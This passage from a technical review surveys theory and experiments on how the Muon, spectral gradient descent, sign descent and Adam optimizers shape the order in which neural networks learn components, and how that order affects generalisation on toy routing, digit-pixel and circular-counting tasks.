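These proofs assume aligned starting weights. Rhee, Simon and Karkada (2026) studied random starting weights in *Muon learns balanced solutions in matrix factorization without slow saddle-to-saddle dynamics*, using simple models and simulations instead of complete proofs. They found that Muon still favours strong components when the model is too small to learn all of them. In their simplest case, a single vector fits a target with two components. If one component is three times as strong as the other, the share of the vector's squared length outside the stronger component's direction falls by a factor of about 460 while the vector grows a hundredfold. Attention heads are also narrow, so a head with fewer dimensions than there are useful directions might still favour the strongest directions under Muon.

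Rhee and colleagues also point out that spectral steps do not shrink when the error shrinks. With a constant learning rate, the weights overshoot the solution and oscillate around it, so the learning rate has to decrease for training to converge.

### Linear attention without head-by-head learning

The heads of a linear attention layer activate one at a time under gradient flow. Dragutinović and colleagues found that they all learn at once under spectral gradient flow on the same in-context regression task. The value, key and query weights of each head grow at speed one, so the head's contribution grows like t³ until it reaches its target. For very long sequences, a head that learns an eigenvector with eigenvalue λ finishes at time λ^(−1/3).

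For the eigenvalues 0.4, 0.3, 0.2 and 0.1 used earlier, the heads finish at times 1.36, 1.49, 1.71 and 2.15. The last head takes 1.6 times as long as the first, compared with 16 times as long under gradient flow. The head for the largest eigenvalue still finishes first, but only because its target, 1/λ, is the smallest.

The theorem assumes that there are as many heads as eigenvectors and that each head starts aligned with a different one. The alignment assumption is stronger here than for gradient flow, which aligns the heads by itself during the plateau. Simulations without this assumption still showed the heads learning together. In a simulation with 20 heads and only two eigenvectors, gradient descent activated only the heads needed, while spectral gradient descent activated all 20.

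The result also depends on stacking the key vectors of all heads into one matrix before orthogonalising the update. If the optimizer treated each rank-one head separately, it would change the length of each head's update but not its direction, and every head would at first turn toward the leading eigenvector. Developers usually apply Muon to all heads together, but Dragutinović and colleagues mention that the team behind the GLM-5 language model found that treating heads separately helped.

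### Tasks where learning everything at once hurts

Does the order of learning affect what a model can do afterwards? Dragutinović and colleagues tested this on three small tasks.

In the routing task, a linear network connects seven input sources to seven outputs, a toy version of a model that handles text, images and sound. Each source represents the numbers 1 to 4 with its own set of perpendicular vectors, and the network has to map each number to the same target vector regardless of the source and output. Each source has its own encoder and each output has its own decoder, but they all share a 64 by 64 matrix in the middle. Training covered only 14 of the 49 source-output pairs.

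Networks trained with stochastic gradient descent (SGD) and spectral gradient descent both fitted the 14 training combinations perfectly. The SGD network also gave the right answers for the 35 unseen combinations, and its shared matrix had a rank of about 4, which is all the task needs. The spectral gradient descent network failed on the unseen combinations, and its shared matrix had a much higher effective rank. This is probably because a component useful for every combination receives gradient from all of them, so it outgrows components that serve only one under gradient descent, but spectral gradient descent removes that advantage.

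The second task used the full Muon optimizer, a small convolutional network and images of handwritten digits. Each training image contained one bright pixel whose position indicated the digit, so the network could learn the shape, the pixel or both. To test which it relied on, the researchers removed the pixel from some test images and moved it to the position for a different digit in others.

With SGD, the network relied on the shape for much longer, and at the end of training still followed the shape more often than the pixel when the two conflicted. With Muon, it followed the pixel more often. The result reversed when the researchers made the pixel brighter. SGD then learned the pixel first, because it had become the stronger feature, and Muon did better on images without the pixel. Learning the strongest feature first therefore helps only if that feature generalises.

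The third task uses the model closest to an ordinary transformer. This model, with two layers, two softmax heads per layer and no feedforward layers, was trained with either SGD or Muon to count in a circle from 1 to 8 in steps of fixed size. With a step of 2, for example, a sequence runs 3, 5, 7, 1, 3. The training sequences used steps of 1, 2, 3, −1 and −3, and the test sequences used a step of −2. The SGD model predicted the test sequences nearly as well as those with a step of 2, while the Muon model did poorly. The SGD solution was close to low-rank and relied mainly on one head, whereas the Muon solution used both heads more equally. The same difference appeared with three or four heads per layer, and when the omitted step was −1.

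This advantage of SGD disappeared when Dragutinović and colleagues replaced squared error with cross-entropy, added layer normalisation or feedforward layers, or reduced the rank of each head from 12 to 8 or 4. Most of these changes make the model more like a real language model. Muon also failed with a single head per layer, so activating several heads at once cannot fully explain its failure. The experiment shows that an optimizer can change how a softmax transformer generalises, but it is weak evidence that Muon harms large models.

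### Where spectral updates help

Davis and Drusvyatskiy (2025), in *When do spectral gradient updates help in deep learning?*, derived a condition for Muon's speed. Let G be the gradient of a weight matrix and A the matrix of activations that enter it. For one well-chosen step of each method, the guaranteed decrease in the loss is, up to a shared constant,

gradient descent: (sum of squared singular values of G) / (largest squared singular value of A)

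spectral step: (sum of singular values of G)² / (sum of squared singular values of A)

The spectral guarantee is better when the nuclear rank of G exceeds the stable rank of the activations A. The nuclear rank is the squared sum of the singular values divided by the sum of their squares. If G has one singular value of 10 and ninety-nine of 1, its nuclear rank is 109²/199, or about 60, although its stable rank is about 2. If A has a stable rank of 5, the spectral step guarantees about 12 times the decrease.

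Davis and Drusvyatskiy proved that activations in randomly initialized feedforward networks and transformer blocks have low stable rank. In a small GPT-style model trained with Muon, the stable rank of the feedforward activations stayed far below its maximum of 3,072. For a simplified regression model, they also proved that the gradient's nuclear rank soon grows in proportion to the dimension and stays high for a substantial part of training.

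The condition concerns how fast the loss falls, not which solution training reaches, so it doesn't contradict the failures on the small tasks. Spectral steps lower the loss faster by using the many weak directions that gradient descent leaves until later.

Weak directions can also matter for generalisation. Vasudeva, Deora and colleagues studied data with rare classes, which correspond to weak components. They proved for a linear model that spectral gradient flow has a lower loss on the rarest class than gradient flow, and that the gap grows until the spectral method has fitted that class. Both methods eventually reach the same solution, so the benefit depends on stopping early. In image classifiers where common classes had 20 times as many examples as rare ones, Muon improved on the rare classes sooner than SGD with normalised steps. Its advantage over Adam was less consistent. Muon learned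 both rare and frequent words faster than Adam on a corpus of simple stories, but Adam did better on the hardest groups in a sentence-comparison task.

### Small batches bring back the order

The spectral theory so far uses the exact gradient, but real training estimates it from small batches. Jacobs and Burkholz (2026) showed in *From Parallel to Sequential* that the resulting noise can restore the order of learning.

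In an aligned linear mode, the spectral step depends only on the sign of the remaining error s − a. Add noise with a standard deviation of 10. An error of 3 then appears positive 62% of the time, which gives an average step of 0.24, and an error of 1 appears positive 54% of the time, for an average step of 0.08. The average step is once again roughly proportional to the error. If the noise is large and shrinks along with the loss, the mode obeys, in rescaled time,

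da/dt = √a (s − a)

compared with a(s − a) for gradient flow. From a start near zero, modes of strengths 3 and 1 reach half strength at times 1.02 and 1.76, so the stronger one comes first again. But the separation is mild. When the strong mode is at 90% of its final strength, the weak one is already at 61%. The long plateaus do not return either, because √a is large enough near zero for a mode to leave in a bounded time however small α is.

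With more layers, the equation approaches the one for two-layer gradient flow. Simulations of matrix reconstruction with small batches showed clearer separation than the two-layer equation predicts, including when the optimizer used momentum. Jacobs and Burkholz suggest this is because real batch noise has low rank, unlike the noise in their model.

They also trained transformers with Muon. In the vision transformer DeiT-small, smaller batches gave a lower effective rank at every learning rate they tried. The effective rank of the query-key product was about 42% higher at the largest batch size than at the smallest. In a language model with 162 million parameters, quadrupling the batch size raised the total effective rank of the weights by only 0.6%, or 0.3% when they increased the learning rate to match.

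These measurements are from the end of training, so they do not show whether directions appeared one at a time. The language models all trained on the same number of tokens, so those trained with larger batches took fewer steps, and their weights may simply have stayed closer to their high-rank random start.

### What the theory covers for Adam

Unlike Muon, Adam rescales each weight's gradient separately. If it used the current gradient instead of running averages, only the gradient's sign would remain. Theorists therefore use sign descent, in which all weights move at the same speed, as a stand-in for Adam.

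For diagonal matrices, sign descent and spectral gradient descent are identical. The proof for diagonal attention relies on stronger gradients producing faster growth, which does not happen under sign descent. Every entry with a non-zero gradient starts to grow immediately, including the query-key entries, whose gradients are tiny but not zero. Extra depth slows the start under gradient flow but not under sign descent. If all the weights in a product start at α, sign descent brings them to 1 in a time of 1 − α, however many there are.

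*Never Saddle for Reparameterized Steepest Descent as Mirror Flow* (Jacobs, Zhou and Burkholz, 2026) proved that sign descent escapes saddles faster than gradient flow in deep diagonal networks, which it treats as a simplified model of the query-key product. In the paper's fine-tuning experiments, SGD with a small learning rate stayed stuck near saddles that Adam escaped.

Full matrices are harder to analyse because sign descent does not preserve the directions in the gradient and can raise its rank. For example, a matrix whose entry in row i and column j is i − j + ½ has rank 2, but the matrix of its signs has full rank. A step of sign descent can therefore add many directions to the weights when the gradient contains only two, so rank growth under Adam does not necessarily mean that the model has learned new components.

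*The Rich and the Simple* (Vasudeva, Lee and colleagues, 2025) does prove theorems for a nonlinear network, a two-layer ReLU network trained on data where one class forms two clusters and the other forms one. Under gradient flow, all the neurons align with a single axis, and the boundary between the classes is a straight line. Under sign descent from a small initialization, the neurons align with three directions, and the boundary bends toward the best possible one. The paper's analysis of Adam with momentum covers only noise-free data and infinitely wide networks.

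These theorems show that the optimizer can change which features a network learns, but they provide little evidence about stagewise learning. Only the first layer is trained, so a neuron's gradient does not shrink with its weights, and there is no slow escape from zero.

In one of the paper's experiments, a coloured patch in each training image indicated the image's class, and the researchers swapped the colours at test time. Accuracy was 86% with Adam and 66.6% with SGD. But in the digit-and-pixel task of Dragutinović and colleagues, SGD did better than Adam at the default pixel brightness. As with Muon, the outcome seems to depend on whether the strongest feature in the data is the useful one.

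Transformers trained with Adam seem to learn in clearer stages than sign descent would suggest. In vision transformers trained with Adam, the learned weight changes gained rank gradually, and small models trained with Adam or AdamW on Markov chains went through clear plateaus. No theorem for Adam or sign descent explains these observations. Batch noise is one possible explanation for the order, since Jacobs and Burkholz's averaging argument also applies to the signs of individual weights. Batch noise would not explain plateaus that lengthen with log(1/α), but the plateaus in these runs could instead come from attention being evenly spread at the start.

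An intervention on the counting task suggests that the order of learning itself matters. Models trained with Adam, AdamW or Muon failed to generalise to the unseen step of −2. Dragutinović and colleagues then imposed an order on AdamW's updates. They started with one head, adding the rows of its query and key matrices one by one, and then activated the next head. The model did better on the unseen step, although its success varied greatly with the learning rate.
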